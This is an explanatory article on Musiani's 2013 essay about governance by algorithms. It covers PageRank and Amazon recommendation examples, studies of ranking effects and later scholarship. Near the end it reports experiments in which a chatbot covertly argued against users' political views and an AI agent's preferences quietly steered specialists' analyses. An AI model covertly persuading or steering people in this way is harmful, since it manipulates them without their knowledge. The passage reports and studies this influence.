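# Francesca Musiani's "Governance by algorithms" (2013) and the idea of rule by algorithm

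## The 2013 essay and the debate it came from

*Governance by algorithms* (2013) is an eight-page essay by Francesca Musiani, a scholar of internet governance, in the Berlin journal *Internet Policy Review*. Musiani argues that the algorithms behind everyday online services help govern, because they organize what people find, read and buy. Her two cases are web search and Amazon's book recommendations. The essay is partly a report on a conference she attended in New York that May, which was the source of many of its questions.

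In 2013 Musiani worked at MINES ParisTech, a Paris engineering school where she had finished a doctorate the year before. She joined the CNRS, France's national research organisation, in 2014. She co-founded its Centre Internet et Société with Mélanie Dulong de Rosnay in 2019, according to CNRS News' author page *Francesca Musiani*, and signed the notice *Annual conference of the CNRS Centre for Internet and Society* (2026) as research professor and director.

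Musiani's approach comes from science and technology studies (STS), the study of how people make technologies and how technologies shape society. In *Internet governance meets STS*, a 2014 statement of her programme from the Centre de Sociologie de l'Innovation, she recalls that internet governance once suggested a remote world of UN bodies, technical standards and acronyms. She proposes to study "governance work" instead, the daily and often invisible operations that build the network's rules, including the development of algorithms. On this view, engineers and users also govern, even if nobody has appointed them to do so.

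Musiani borrows her definition of "algorithm" from the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who describes a coded procedure that turns input data into a desired output by specified calculations. The definition is broad, and Gillespie points out in *The Relevance of Algorithms* that such a procedure need not be software and that people once did this kind of calculation by hand. In *Politicizing algorithms by other means*, Jaton and Vinck (2022) later complained that the standard definition, a computerised method for solving problems, is too thin to be much use in public debate.

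Musiani does not define "governance", which in the literature she works in means steering behaviour through rules, norms and technical arrangements, whether by states, companies, engineers or users. Governance *of* algorithms means regulating them through law, institutions or industry rules, while governance *by* algorithms is the ordering of people's behaviour and choices by algorithms and those who run them. The research field that studies both is called "algorithmic governance", though many authors use that phrase only for governance by algorithms, as Musiani does in the headings of her two cases.

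The "by" in "Governance by algorithms" is ambiguous. In the English abstract, Musiani writes of algorithms' regulation of our society, as if the algorithms themselves did the ruling. In *Governance e algoritmi* (2013), her Italian version of the essay's first half, she writes *per mezzo degli algoritmi*, "by means of algorithms", which makes them tools that someone uses. She also posted the essay on a French research blog as *La gouvernance des algorithmes* (2013), which can mean governance by algorithms or governance of algorithms.

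### The New York conference

"Governing Algorithms" took place at New York University on 16 and 17 May 2013. Ziewitz (2013), announcing it on a mailing list, listed the organisers as Solon Barocas, Sophie Hood, Helen Nissenbaum and himself. Musiani thought they had made the title ambiguous on purpose. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, then at IBM and one of the speakers, also noticed the ambiguity. In *Occupy algorithms*, Hardt (2013) wrote that the title has two rather opposite meanings: algorithms already govern much of our lives, and we would like to govern them, in the sense of controlling and understanding them.

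On the first afternoon, NYU Law reported, a computer scientist gave a view of algorithms and a data scientist told stories from digital advertising. On the second day, four main speakers each presented a written response to a "provocation piece", and two other scholars responded to each speaker. Gillespie spoke about the algorithms that select relevant information. The lawyer Frank Pasquale discussed credit scoring, financial modelling and high-frequency trading. Lucas Introna, of Lancaster University, distinguished an algorithm's code from what the code does when it runs, and Daniel Neyland, of Goldsmiths in London, described working on the ethics of a video surveillance system.

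Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz (2013) wrote the provocation, *Governing Algorithms*. They start with grand claims made at the time, such as that algorithms had already written symphonies as moving as Beethoven's. They then ask what exactly algorithms "do", what role such arguments give to "algorithms", and how researchers might turn the "problem of algorithms" into something they can usefully study. Their stated purpose was to challenge the idea that "the algorithm" is one coherent category. The call for the conference, which survives on the site of a co-sponsor, the Intel Science & Technology Center for Social Computing, uses "govern" instead of "do" in the opening question and lists agency, accountability, secrecy and resistance among the themes.

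Musiani adopted the call's themes but less of its doubt. She notes that people take much about algorithms for granted. But she quotes the call's opening line, on algorithms as powerful entities that control, govern and sort, and omits the next line, that the nature of these orderings is far from clear. Ziewitz, one of the organisers, instead treated the image of algorithms as powerful yet inscrutable as something to explain, asking in the introduction to a 2016 special issue what sustains it.

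### The argument in order

Musiani begins with classification. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star had argued in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) that categories invisibly order human interaction and that information systems rest on them. Musiani thinks this matters more than ever now that most people get most of their information through the internet. She draws on the French sociologist Dominique Cardon for the point that power in digital services goes to those who own data and especially to those who can make it intelligible. She takes the phrase "politics by other means" from Bruno Latour's book on Pasteur.

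These ideas lead to Musiani's central claim, that the algorithms underneath everyday technologies are also "artefacts of governance". She means technical objects that distribute power and set rules while doing their practical job. A search engine, for example, finds pages, but the order it puts them in also determines which speakers get an audience. Musiani states this claim more than she derives it, so the support has to come from what follows.

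The following list comes from Gillespie, who writes only about "public relevance algorithms", which pick out what is most relevant from the traces of people's activities, preferences and expressions. He finds six dimensions in which these algorithms have political weight. Musiani gives the list without examples, so the examples here are Gillespie's.

1. Patterns of inclusion, meaning the choices about what enters an index and what stays out. In 2009 more than 57,000 gay-friendly books vanished from Amazon's sales lists after an accidental "adult" label, because the sales-rank algorithm ignored books with that label.
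2. Cycles of anticipation, meaning providers' attempts to know and predict their users. The recommendation service Hunch.com boasted that it could know a person's preferences with 80 to 85% accuracy from the answers to five questions.
3. The evaluation of relevance, meaning the criteria for what counts as relevant and legitimate. Twitter described the criteria for its "Trends" list only in general terms and never said how it weighed them.
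4. The promise of objectivity, meaning the use of an algorithm's technical character as a guarantee of impartiality. Google regularly claimed not to manipulate its results, yet altered them after complaints about a racist image of Michelle Obama.
5. Entanglement with practice, meaning the ways users adapt to algorithms and fight over them. People add hashtags so that Twitter's search will pick up their posts, and file-sharers spelled a singer's name "Britny Speers" to slip past the record industry's software.
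6. The production of calculated publics, meaning the groups that algorithms present back to their members. When Amazon reports what "customers like you" bought, only Amazon knows who those customers are.

Musiani's paraphrase is close, but it leaves out how the criteria are "obscured from us", which is part of Gillespie's third dimension, and who is best placed to benefit from knowledge of a public, which is part of his sixth. She also omits his warning about the whole list, that sociologists must resist putting technology "in the explanatory driver's seat" and should look for the human and institutional choices behind the mechanism.

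Musiani draws from the list what she calls "double automation". People give algorithms tasks that nobody could perform manually, so the algorithms analyze data automatically, and the results are then used to automate decisions. In credit scoring, for example, which was Pasquale's topic in New York, software turns a borrower's record into a number, and a lender's system can refuse the loan because of that number, with no person weighing the case at either stage.

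Double automation does not obviously follow from the six dimensions. Most of them concern what people do around an algorithm, such as choosing the data, promising impartiality or adjusting their posts. Gillespie says that designers put a good deal of judgement into these systems, and that this judgement is then "submerged and automated". If he is right, somebody did make the decision, but they made it earlier and for everyone at once. The word "decision" also covers different kinds of act. Refusing a loan settles something for the borrower, whereas placing a book at the top of a page determines what shoppers see first but lets them choose whether to buy it.

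Musiani moves from double automation to agency, the capacity to act and make a difference. Drawing on the provocation paper, she asks who the arbiters of algorithms are, whether designing an algorithm asserts authority over more than the algorithm itself, and what autonomy algorithms have, "if any". She writes that asking these questions means examining the responsibility of algorithms, their creators and their users, and the balance of power among them.

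After the two cases, the essay closes with two questions, again credited to Barocas and colleagues. The first is how institutions should rule algorithms, including whether legal reasoning should move to the coding itself, and whether particular fields should have more regulation, what it would look like and whether it would be possible. The second is how far we live in a world that algorithms rule, and "what it would mean to resist them". Musiani does not discuss resistance further, and in 2019 Velkova and Kaun still wrote in *Algorithmic resistance* that researchers had said little about users' ability to resist. Milan gave a fuller answer in 2024, in the journal that had published Musiani's essay. *Resistance in the data-driven society* reviews six tactics: self-defence, subversion, avoidance, literacy, counter-imagination and advocacy campaigning.

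### Assertions and open questions

Musiani's essay draws on the conference and other people's writing. She gathered no data of her own, whether from experiments, interviews or records of what users did. *Internet Policy Review* received the text on 2 July 2013, reviewed it on 8 July and published it on 9 August.

Musiani asserts outright that algorithms are artefacts of governance, that search engines in effect decide "what must be seen" and so help to set the public agenda, and that Amazon's recommendations influence book purchases every day. The last two claims are about behaviour, so an experiment could support or undermine them, but she offers no measurements for either.

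By contrast, Musiani treats accountability and the autonomy of algorithms only as questions. She names designers, users and algorithms as possible bearers of responsibility but does not divide it among them. Her descriptions of search also differ on who holds power. She calls the order of information on the web a co-production of users and computational tools, which spreads the power among millions of people who link to one another. Soon afterwards she writes that Google's PageRank algorithm "arbitrates" on what is important, which places the power in Google's formula. Nobody at the conference seems to have had a settled answer either. Hardt wrote that he had no idea how to approach the question of who should answer for the actions of a video surveillance system. The university returned to the subject in February 2015 with NYU Law's *Algorithms and Accountability Conference*.

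Musiani never uses the word "opacity", which means that the people a system affects cannot see or understand how it works. She writes instead about the "invisibility" of classification and about trade secrets, describing part of Google's algorithm, and the details of Amazon's, as "an industrial secret". These are different problems, because a category can be invisible simply because everyone has stopped noticing it, and publishing the algorithm would not change that. Gillespie observes that most users never dwell on the criteria algorithms use. He adds that companies change their algorithms constantly and show different versions to different users, so a snapshot would soon be out of date.

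The essay also does not discuss a dispute in New York over whether secrecy might be justified. Pasquale blamed the failures of credit scoring largely on a lack of transparency. The financial industry replies that people would manipulate the formula if they knew it, and Hardt thought this reply was not unreasonable. He gives the example of a finding that the number of books in the parents' home predicts a pupil's success at high school. If an entrance test used that signal, parents would buy books and the signal would no longer predict anything, even if no one lied. This problem does not arise in classifying rocks, because rocks do not respond to the classifier. Hardt hoped that computer scientists might design algorithms that are provably robust to manipulation, which would remove much of the case for secrecy.

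### From shaping to governing

Few people dispute that a ranking shapes what people see, but saying that it governs them is a stronger claim. A river shapes where people build their houses without governing them, so rule must involve something more than shaping. That could be an intention to steer people, authority over them, or the lack of an easy way out.

Musiani mentions Google's "quasi-monopoly", which would make leaving Google hard for anyone who wants to be found through search, though less so for someone who only wants to look something up. She makes no comparable claim about Amazon, and readers can ignore its book suggestions and lose very little.

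Intention is easier to find, though more in Gillespie than in Musiani. Gillespie writes that because no independent measure of relevance exists, engineers decide which results look "right" and adjust the algorithm until it returns them. That is deliberate steering, even if the aim is to satisfy customers rather than make them obey. But an STS scholar may well reject the requirement of intention. Nobody at Amazon meant to hide 57,000 books, but they disappeared anyway. If artefacts can distribute power by accident, requiring intention excludes some of the most important cases.

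The essay is weakest on authority. Musiani calls PageRank a "gatekeeper", a "benevolent dictator" and the "master switch" of the internet, all phrases she borrows from other writers, but these metaphors don't show that anyone rules. Gillespie's fourth dimension, which describes algorithms as "stabilizers of trust", offered better material. People accept a ranking as fair because it seems to come from a machine without opinions, which gives it a standing that an advertiser's list would lack. Musiani reports this dimension but doesn't apply it to either of her cases, search and bookselling. Credit scoring would have met all three conditions fairly well, since the lender intends to sort people, has the power to refuse them, and leaves them few alternatives. However, she gives finance and facial recognition only a single sentence near the end.

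Musiani's best defence is probably that she never meant rule in so strong a sense. If governance is the daily work of building order, then ranking and recommending are governance by definition, and little separates shaping from governing. Introna (2016), in *Algorithms, governance, and governmentality*, took academic writing as a case and drew on Michel Foucault's notion of governmentality, a kind of rule that works through the way people learn to conduct themselves, without commands. Gillespie's hashtags would fit that notion well. But Musiani herself notes that recommending books used to be the job of booksellers, librarians and friends. Under so wide a definition, a librarian who sets out a display of books is governing too, and Musiani offers no way to tell how much more Amazon governs.

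## Search ranking and product recommendation, the essay's two cases

### Web search

Musiani begins her account of search with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a public space needs both freedom of expression and discussion that draws people together. She writes that the web clearly has the first, but that the second is less certain. She then cites the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who argued that journalists, librarians and editors no longer have a monopoly on selecting information. In Benkler's account, people cite and quote one another in small circles of conversation, and search engines turn those citations into a ranking. The ranking looks like a consensus, though nobody can trace it to any particular person. The order matters politically because readers see the top of the list and seldom reach the end.

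The algorithm Musiani has in mind is PageRank. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published it in 1998, when they were still at Stanford. It scores a page by the links that lead to it. In its usual modern form, the formula is:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

PR(p) is the score of page p, N is the number of pages, and L(q) is the number of links on page q. The sum (Σ) runs over every page q that links to p. The damping factor d, usually 0.85, is the probability that an imaginary surfer follows a random link instead of jumping to a random page. A page's score is the share of time this surfer would spend there in the long run.

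Take a web of three pages, in which A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With d = 0.85, the first term is 0.15/3 = 0.05, which gives three equations:

- PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)
- PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2
- PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × (PR(A)/2 + PR(B))

The solution is about 0.388 for A, 0.215 for B and 0.397 for C. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores nearly twice as high because its link comes from C, which has the highest score and links only to A. B's link comes from A, and B gets only half of what A passes on.

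This toy web also helps clarify a tension in Musiani's essay, which describes users and software ordering the web together but also Google's formula deciding alone. If A's owner deletes the link to C, the three pages form a ring and each scores one third, so B's score rises by more than half though B's owner has done nothing. Google could also raise B's score, to about 0.256, by setting d to 0.5 with the original links unchanged. "Co-production" is a fair description, because site owners supply the links and Google decides what a link is worth. But the parties are very unequal, since a site owner can change only a few links while a new value of d changes scores across the whole web.

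Musiani applies the name "PageRank" too broadly, to Google's whole ranking system. She lists criteria that include citations, visits or clicks, recommendations, and the speed at which news spreads. Of these, the PageRank formula includes only citations, in the form of links. It doesn't include the words of the query either, so a page's link score is the same whatever the user types and isn't enough to determine what is relevant to a particular search. Brin and Page's prototype already combined the link score with other evidence, such as where the query words appeared on a page.

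### Amazon's recommendations

A recommender system is software that selects items for a user based on records of what that user and others have done. For Amazon's system, Musiani cites *Amazon.com Recommendations* (Linden, Smith and York, 2003), an article by three people who worked on it. Earlier systems looked for customers with similar purchases and suggested what those customers had bought. Amazon had more than 29 million customers, and comparing a shopper with all of them took too long for a web page that had to appear at once. The engineers compared items instead, a method they called item-to-item collaborative filtering.

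The program does the slow part in advance. For each item, it records what else each buyer bought. It then calculates how similar each pair of items is and stores the results in a table. When a shopper arrives, the program looks up the items most similar to those the shopper has bought or rated, combines them, and recommends the most popular or most closely correlated. This step is fast because the time it takes depends only on how many items the shopper has bought or rated.

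Everything turns on what "similar" means. One could simply count shared buyers. Linden and colleagues mention a common alternative, the cosine measure, which for plain purchase records is the number of shared buyers divided by the square root of the product of the two items' buyer totals. Suppose that book X has 4 buyers:

| Compared with book X | Buyers | Shared with X | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
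| Bestseller | 100 | 3 | 3/√(4 × 100) = 0.15 |
| Niche book | 4 | 2 | 2/√(4 × 4) = 0.50 |

The raw count ranks the bestseller first, by 3 to 2, because more of X's readers also bought it. Cosine similarity ranks the niche book first, by 0.50 to 0.15, because its readership more closely resembles X's. Neither formula is mistaken, but ranking by raw count would put a bestseller beside a great many books simply because it shares a few buyers with nearly all of them.

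The choice of formula is therefore a choice about who gets an audience. Linden and colleagues wrote that recommendations should help customers discover new and interesting items, and they criticised methods that return only popular titles by the same author. Their position supports Musiani's idea of an "artefact of governance" better than her own description of Amazon does, because it locates the rule inside the technical work. Even with a similarity formula, though, the bestseller may come back if the final step favours the most popular of the similar items.

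Musiani also describes the system more broadly than the article she cites. She writes that Amazon drew on both purchase records and content, treating two books as similar if they share many words. Linden and colleagues, however, present searching by keyword, author or subject as a rival method and call its recommendations relatively poor. Musiani adds that Amazon's database may include demographics, the sites a person visited beforehand and clicking habits. That may well have been true by 2013, but she gives no source for it.

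### How secret the algorithms were

Musiani calls the details of Amazon's algorithm an industrial secret, but she also calls the algorithm "patented", and inventors must disclose an invention to patent it. The international application, *Collaborative recommendations using item-to-item similarity mappings* (2000), was public thirteen years before her essay. Linden and colleagues cite the US patent of the same title and print the steps for building the similarity table. A competent programmer could have built a working version from their article.

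That programmer could not have rebuilt Amazon's own system, because Linden and colleagues never say which similarity measure Amazon used and publish no purchase records or weights. They report that customers responded to recommendations far more often than to banner advertisements, but they give no figures. A 2003 article also could not disclose what Amazon was running ten years later.

Google's case was similar, but Musiani is more careful about it, writing that the recipe "partly" remains a secret. The PageRank formula had been public since 1998, but Google did not disclose how it weighted that score against the other evidence it used to rank pages.

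The undisclosed data probably matters more than the undisclosed code. An author whose book never appears beside X can read how cosine similarity works, but can't calculate the score without knowing who bought X. A duty to disclose ranking criteria, like those in later laws, would not by itself provide that information. Musiani's earlier point that power goes to those who own data and can make it intelligible fits this case better than her discussion of secret algorithms.

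### Whether recommendations and rankings change behaviour

Musiani's claim that Amazon's recommendations influence purchases every day is hard to test by counting clicks. A shopper who looks at gloves and clicks on a recommended hat may have been about to search for a hat anyway. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) tried to separate clicks caused by recommendations from clicks by shoppers who would have found the product anyway. They used the browsing records of 2.1 million people on Amazon from September 2013 to May 2014, just after the essay appeared.

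They looked for moments when visits to one product suddenly jumped while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed roughly level. If 100 extra visitors produce 3 extra clicks on a recommended book, and interest in that book hasn't otherwise risen, the recommendation caused those 3 clicks. Across more than 4,000 products with sudden jumps, the rate was about 3%. Shoppers ordinarily clicked about four times as often, so at least 75% of the clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations. By a simple count, about 30% of visits to Amazon's product pages came from recommendations, and this correction lowers the figure to roughly 8%.

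Sharma and colleagues studied only the list of what other buyers of a product had bought, which was the same for every visitor. Their sample over-represented popular products and e-books. Encryption hid the purchases, so they measured page views instead, which leaves the essay's claim about buying untested. An experiment they cite, by Belluf and colleagues, had a similar result. It randomly gave or denied recommendations to 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site, and those who got them viewed 5 to 9% more pages. Recommendations therefore seem to be largely a convenience for most shoppers. The extra visits could matter much more to the seller of an obscure book, which an average would not show.

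Search order had larger effects on undecided voters. In 2015 the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched candidates on a mock search engine, and the experimenters varied which candidate the top results favoured. A biased order could shift voting preferences by 20% or more, in relative terms, so a rise from 100 supporters to 120 would count as 20%. In most of the experiments, Americans read about an Australian election because they were unlikely to have a view on it. The fifth took place during India's 2014 election. The experiments show that whoever controls a ranking could steer some voters, often without their noticing, but they are not evidence that Google did so.

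### Search with AI summaries

In 2013 Google ranked pages that other people had written, and now it also generates its own text. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes how Google's systems decide when to add an AI summary, which can appear above all other results. The gatekeeper metaphor is now both stronger and less exact, because the company that ranks the sources can also write what readers see first.

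In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results pages on four debated health topics. Each page had a summary stressing benefits, a summary stressing harms, or no summary. Summaries moved attitudes towards their own stance by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while those about benefits had no clear effect on either. Summaries affected attitudes slightly more at the top of the page than in the middle. But people answered straight after reading a page they had not searched for, so the results are weak evidence about lasting opinions.

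The effect on where people go is clearer. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a browser extension to follow 1,065 US users for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid Google's summaries and moved the ordinary results up. On searches that triggered a summary, users clicked on ordinary results 0.61 times per search when the summary was hidden and 0.38 times when it was shown, a reduction of 38%. Clicks on advertisements and satisfaction with search did not change. In a later account, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8% and found that links inside the summaries attracted only about 8% of all clicks.

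This is probably the best evidence for Musiani's claim about search. Users searched as usual, but Google's design decision took a large share of visits away from the sites that supply the information. Google has more power here over publishers than over readers, who can scroll past a summary.

### Reordered feeds

Social media feeds, which Musiani did not use as a case, rank items much as search engines do, and researchers can now rearrange them without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this on X, formerly Twitter, with 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. They changed feeds for the last seven days of a ten-day experiment. Moving hostile political posts down made people about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, while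 inserting extra ones at random points made people about 2.5 degrees colder. About three quarters of the participants reported no effect on their experience of X.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a larger and longer test, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings for up to six months. The alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by only 0.03 standard deviations on average, and had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. The researchers predict that a platform could achieve more, since it could change the feed for everyone at once and on phones too.

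Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes when researchers replaced the usual feed with a chronological one. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on policies and current events. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which the researchers offer as a reason for the earlier results. Neither change affected which party people identified with.

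The explanation seems to lie in whom people follow. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after they stopped using it. Users on X could leave the algorithm with one click, but part of its influence remained in the accounts they followed. This complicates the idea that people are free of an algorithm's rule if they can easily leave it. Still, an effect of this size means that the algorithm influences opinion at the margin and is far from commanding it.

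### Chatbots

Covert persuasion by a chatbot had little effect on people's political views in one experiment, even though chatbots can argue with each user individually. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert steering moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

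The comparison is evidence against the fear that hidden influence must be the most powerful kind, though the covert chatbot could argue only when the topic came up. Velez and colleagues add that a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect may also fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again that September.

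The effects are much larger when people hand over part of their work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study from the AI company Anthropic and its fellows programme, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to extend or end a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible methods the agent would favour. The specialists didn't know this, and they chose the agent's preferred method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preferences alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. When the specialists explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

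This comes closer to Musiani's "double automation" than her own two cases do, because software did much of the analysis and its output then shaped a decision. Nobody had to abandon a firmly held opinion. The sample was small, however, and the researchers had designed both options to be reasonable, so the specialists risked little by deferring. The experiment can't show whether they would have followed the agent towards a choice they thought was wrong.

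## How scholars have used the essay since 2013, and how Musiani revised it

Musiani's essay is a small part of the research now known by names such as "algorithmic governance" and "algorithmic regulation". Other scholars supplied most of the definitions and typologies, and Musiani drew on several of them when she rewrote the essay in Italian in 2021.

### Who cites the essay

On 28 May 2026, CitEc, a citation index that mainly covers economics, listed four works citing the essay, but two are copies of the same article. The resulting count of three is weak evidence about the essay's influence, since the index misses much of communication research and omits even Musiani's own later chapter.

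Two of the three works appeared in the journal that published the essay. *Doing internet governance* (Epstein, Katzenbach and Musiani, 2016) introduces a special issue and cites the essay, together with Ziewitz's 2016 introduction, for discussions of "the governing power of algorithms themselves". *Algorithmic governance* (Katzenbach and Ulbricht, 2019) surveys the field and lists the essay among its references. The third work, *What rules?* (Gahnberg, 2021), treats the governance of AI as a problem of governing artificial agents.

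Searching for "Musiani 2013" can mislead, because she published two pieces in *Internet Policy Review* that year. A conference paper by the Zurich media scholar Latzer cites "Musiani 2013" and four other works for the common argument that software and algorithms increasingly have governing powers, much as laws do, but the citation may refer to her other piece, *Network architecture as internet governance*. Just and Latzer's 2016 article has the same main title as the essay, *Governance by Algorithms*, but cites that other piece, as an example of how a decentralised design for video streaming could protect privacy.

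Where their purpose is clear, scholars cite Musiani's work as general support for the idea that algorithms order society. Epstein and colleagues come close to crediting her work with the distinction between governance of algorithms and governance by algorithms. Neither they nor Latzer uses it as evidence about Google or Amazon.

### Who came first

Musiani credits the double meaning of "governing algorithms" to the organisers of the New York conference. Latzer and Just (2020), in *Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet*, credit the distinction to a 2016 publication by their own Zurich group, which had circulated a working paper on the subject in 2014. Musiani published both meanings earlier, in August 2013.

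The idea predates Musiani's essay. The sociologist A. Aneesh introduced the word "algocracy" in 2006 for a way of organising work in which software limits what workers can do, so no supervisor needs to give the order. In *Governance algoritmica*, a chapter in an Italian introduction to the ethics of AI and robotics, Musiani (2021) writes that Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns were using the term *gouvernance algorithmique* in 2010. She traces the idea to Langdon Winner's 1980 article on the politics of artefacts and to the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's slogan "code is law". She credits the concept's development in 2013 to the conference provocation and a study of algorithmic governance in Wikipedia. She mentions her own essay only in a note, as one of three texts that the chapter updates.

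### From two cases to nine functions

Musiani described two services. Just and Latzer wanted to know how far such services extend, so they started from their group's survey of more than 80. They narrowed the subject to "algorithmic selection", the automated assignment of relevance to selected pieces of information, and sorted the services into nine functions, two of which Musiani's cases cover: search, aggregation, surveillance, forecasting, filtering, recommendation, scoring, content production and allocation.

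Just and Latzer describe all of them with one model. The input is a user's request, what the service knows about the user, and a set of data. In the middle stage, which they call throughput, statistical operations pick items from the data and assign relevance to them. The output may be a ranking, a recommendation, an advertising bid or a text, and often becomes input for the next round.

The essay leaves out that return path, which matters for Amazon. The niche book from the earlier example had 4 buyers, 2 of whom had also bought book X, and its cosine similarity to X was 0.50. If Amazon's recommendation led one more buyer of X to buy the niche book, it would have 5 buyers and share 3 with X, and its similarity would rise to 3/√(4 × 5), or about 0.67. The purchase would count as more evidence that the books belong together, although Amazon's own recommendation caused it.

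Just and Latzer also examined the ten most visited websites of July 2015. All ten used algorithmic selection, and companies ran all but Wikipedia. Algorithmic selection was a core service on seven of the sites and only supported the main service on Amazon, Wikipedia and the Chinese shopping site Taobao. By this measure Musiani's cases differ more than her parallel headings suggest, because a search engine's product is the ranking, while Amazon uses rankings to sell other products.

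From this Just and Latzer argue that algorithms help construct people's picture of reality, as newspapers and television do, except that a personalised service selects content separately for each user. They expect more individualisation, commercialisation and inequality as a result, and less transparency and control. Their survey is good evidence that these services are everywhere and that a few global companies run them, but it can't show how much anyone's beliefs have changed. Latzer and Just later called the research on "filter bubbles" inconclusive, with some studies finding like-minded networks and others finding more diverse opinion.

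They also cautioned that the phrase "algorithmic decision-making" may be misleading, because many internet services, such as search engines and recommender systems, assist human decisions without replacing them. This caution applies directly to Musiani's "double automation".

### Whether governing requires a goal

The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2018), in *Algorithmic regulation*, set a stricter test. In her sense, a system regulates only if it manages risk or alters behaviour to reach a goal set in advance. It must also continually collect data from the activity it regulates, and use the data to refine its own operations or prompt someone else to refine them. A motorway system that adjusts the speed limit to the traffic could pass this test, but a sign with a fixed limit fails it.

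Yeung then distinguishes eight forms by three features, each with two options. The standard of behaviour can be fixed or adaptive. The system can respond to past or predicted conduct. It can enforce the standard automatically or recommend an action to a person. A predictive policing program that directs officers to a street, for example, works from predictions and leaves enforcement to people.

Amazon's recommendations probably meet Yeung's definition, since Amazon wants to sell more and learns from each purchase. The accidental disappearance of 57,000 books from its sales lists fits the definition less easily. The definition is more precise because it excludes such accidents or treats them as failures of regulation.

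Epstein and colleagues take the opposite view. They understand governance as social ordering, which includes the everyday work of people who maintain a system or challenge it, and they accept that people can govern unintentionally through things they do for other reasons. They consider it an advantage of STS that researchers don't need a single precise definition before they begin. This is sensible for a field study, since a definition fixed too early might exclude things the researcher would otherwise have discovered. But under this approach, nearly everything engineers do counts as governance.

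Musiani's work on infrastructure depends on the wide definition. *Governance by infrastructure* (2016), written with the internet governance scholar Laura DeNardis, treats algorithms as one of many technical arrangements that carry political weight. Others include the agreements by which network operators exchange traffic and the domain name system, which translates a site's name into the numerical address that computers use. DeNardis calls these "control points". If a court orders a registry to stop translating a name, the site becomes unreachable for most people, however high Google ranks it. Ranking, the essay's subject, is a common form of power over information online, but demotion in a ranking is milder than losing a domain name, because anyone who knows the address can still visit the site.

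Gritsenko and Wood (2020), in *Algorithmic governance: A modes of governance approach*, asked how algorithms change existing governance. They compared three policy problems, each under a different mode of governance: speeding under rules the state enforces from above, disinformation under self-governance, and social sharing under shared governance. In each, algorithms increased efficiency and reduced the discretion of those who govern. For instance, a police officer can let a speeding driver off with a warning, but an automated camera system can do so only if its designers built in that option.

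This is more useful than another definition because it gives researchers something to compare before and after an algorithm is introduced. It only partly answers the earlier question of how much more Amazon governs than a librarian with a display of books. The discretion that Gritsenko and Wood discuss belongs to those who govern, and losing it need not reduce the choices of the people they govern, some of whom might prefer a traffic camera to an officer who lets off his friends.

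### The algorithm as a myth

Ziewitz's introduction, *Governing Algorithms: Myth, Mess, and Methods*, begins with somebody asking what an algorithm is. Ziewitz then lists other writers' claims that capitalist power works through algorithms, that they are a key to interpreting modernity, and that they acquire "the sensibility of truth". He calls the usual story an "algorithmic drama" in two acts. The algorithm first appears as a powerful actor, then turns out to be impossible to see into, which makes it even more impressive.

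Musiani's essay fits this description in places. On her first page, algorithms control and sort, and both of her cases involve trade secrets. Epstein and colleagues nonetheless cite her and Ziewitz together on "the governing power of algorithms themselves", which is a little odd because Ziewitz wanted to know why people find that power so convincing.

A related objection is that writers treat "the algorithm" as one uniform thing. Barocas and colleagues raised it before the conference, and Musiani's essay is open to it too. She uses the same word in discussing link scores, purchase records, facial recognition and financial markets, though these systems use different data and affect people in different ways.

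Katzenbach and Ulbricht have the best reply on uniformity. They compared predictive policing with automated content moderation and concluded that algorithmic governance is "multiple, contingent and contested", with interests, power and resistance shaping it differently in different jurisdictions. Just and Latzer reply with what they call co-evolution, in which developers design software, users change it and are changed by it, and societies influence both through law and markets, so neither technology nor society comes first.

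These replies deal with uniformity better than with myth. Just and Latzer still describe algorithms as "increasingly autonomous actors", based on a survey of what services do and who owns them. Ziewitz could fairly ask what they observed that an account of companies and engineers would have missed. They could point to the loop in the Amazon example, where the result depends on accumulated purchases that no engineer chose. This makes the outcome hard to predict, but it doesn't show that the program is an actor.

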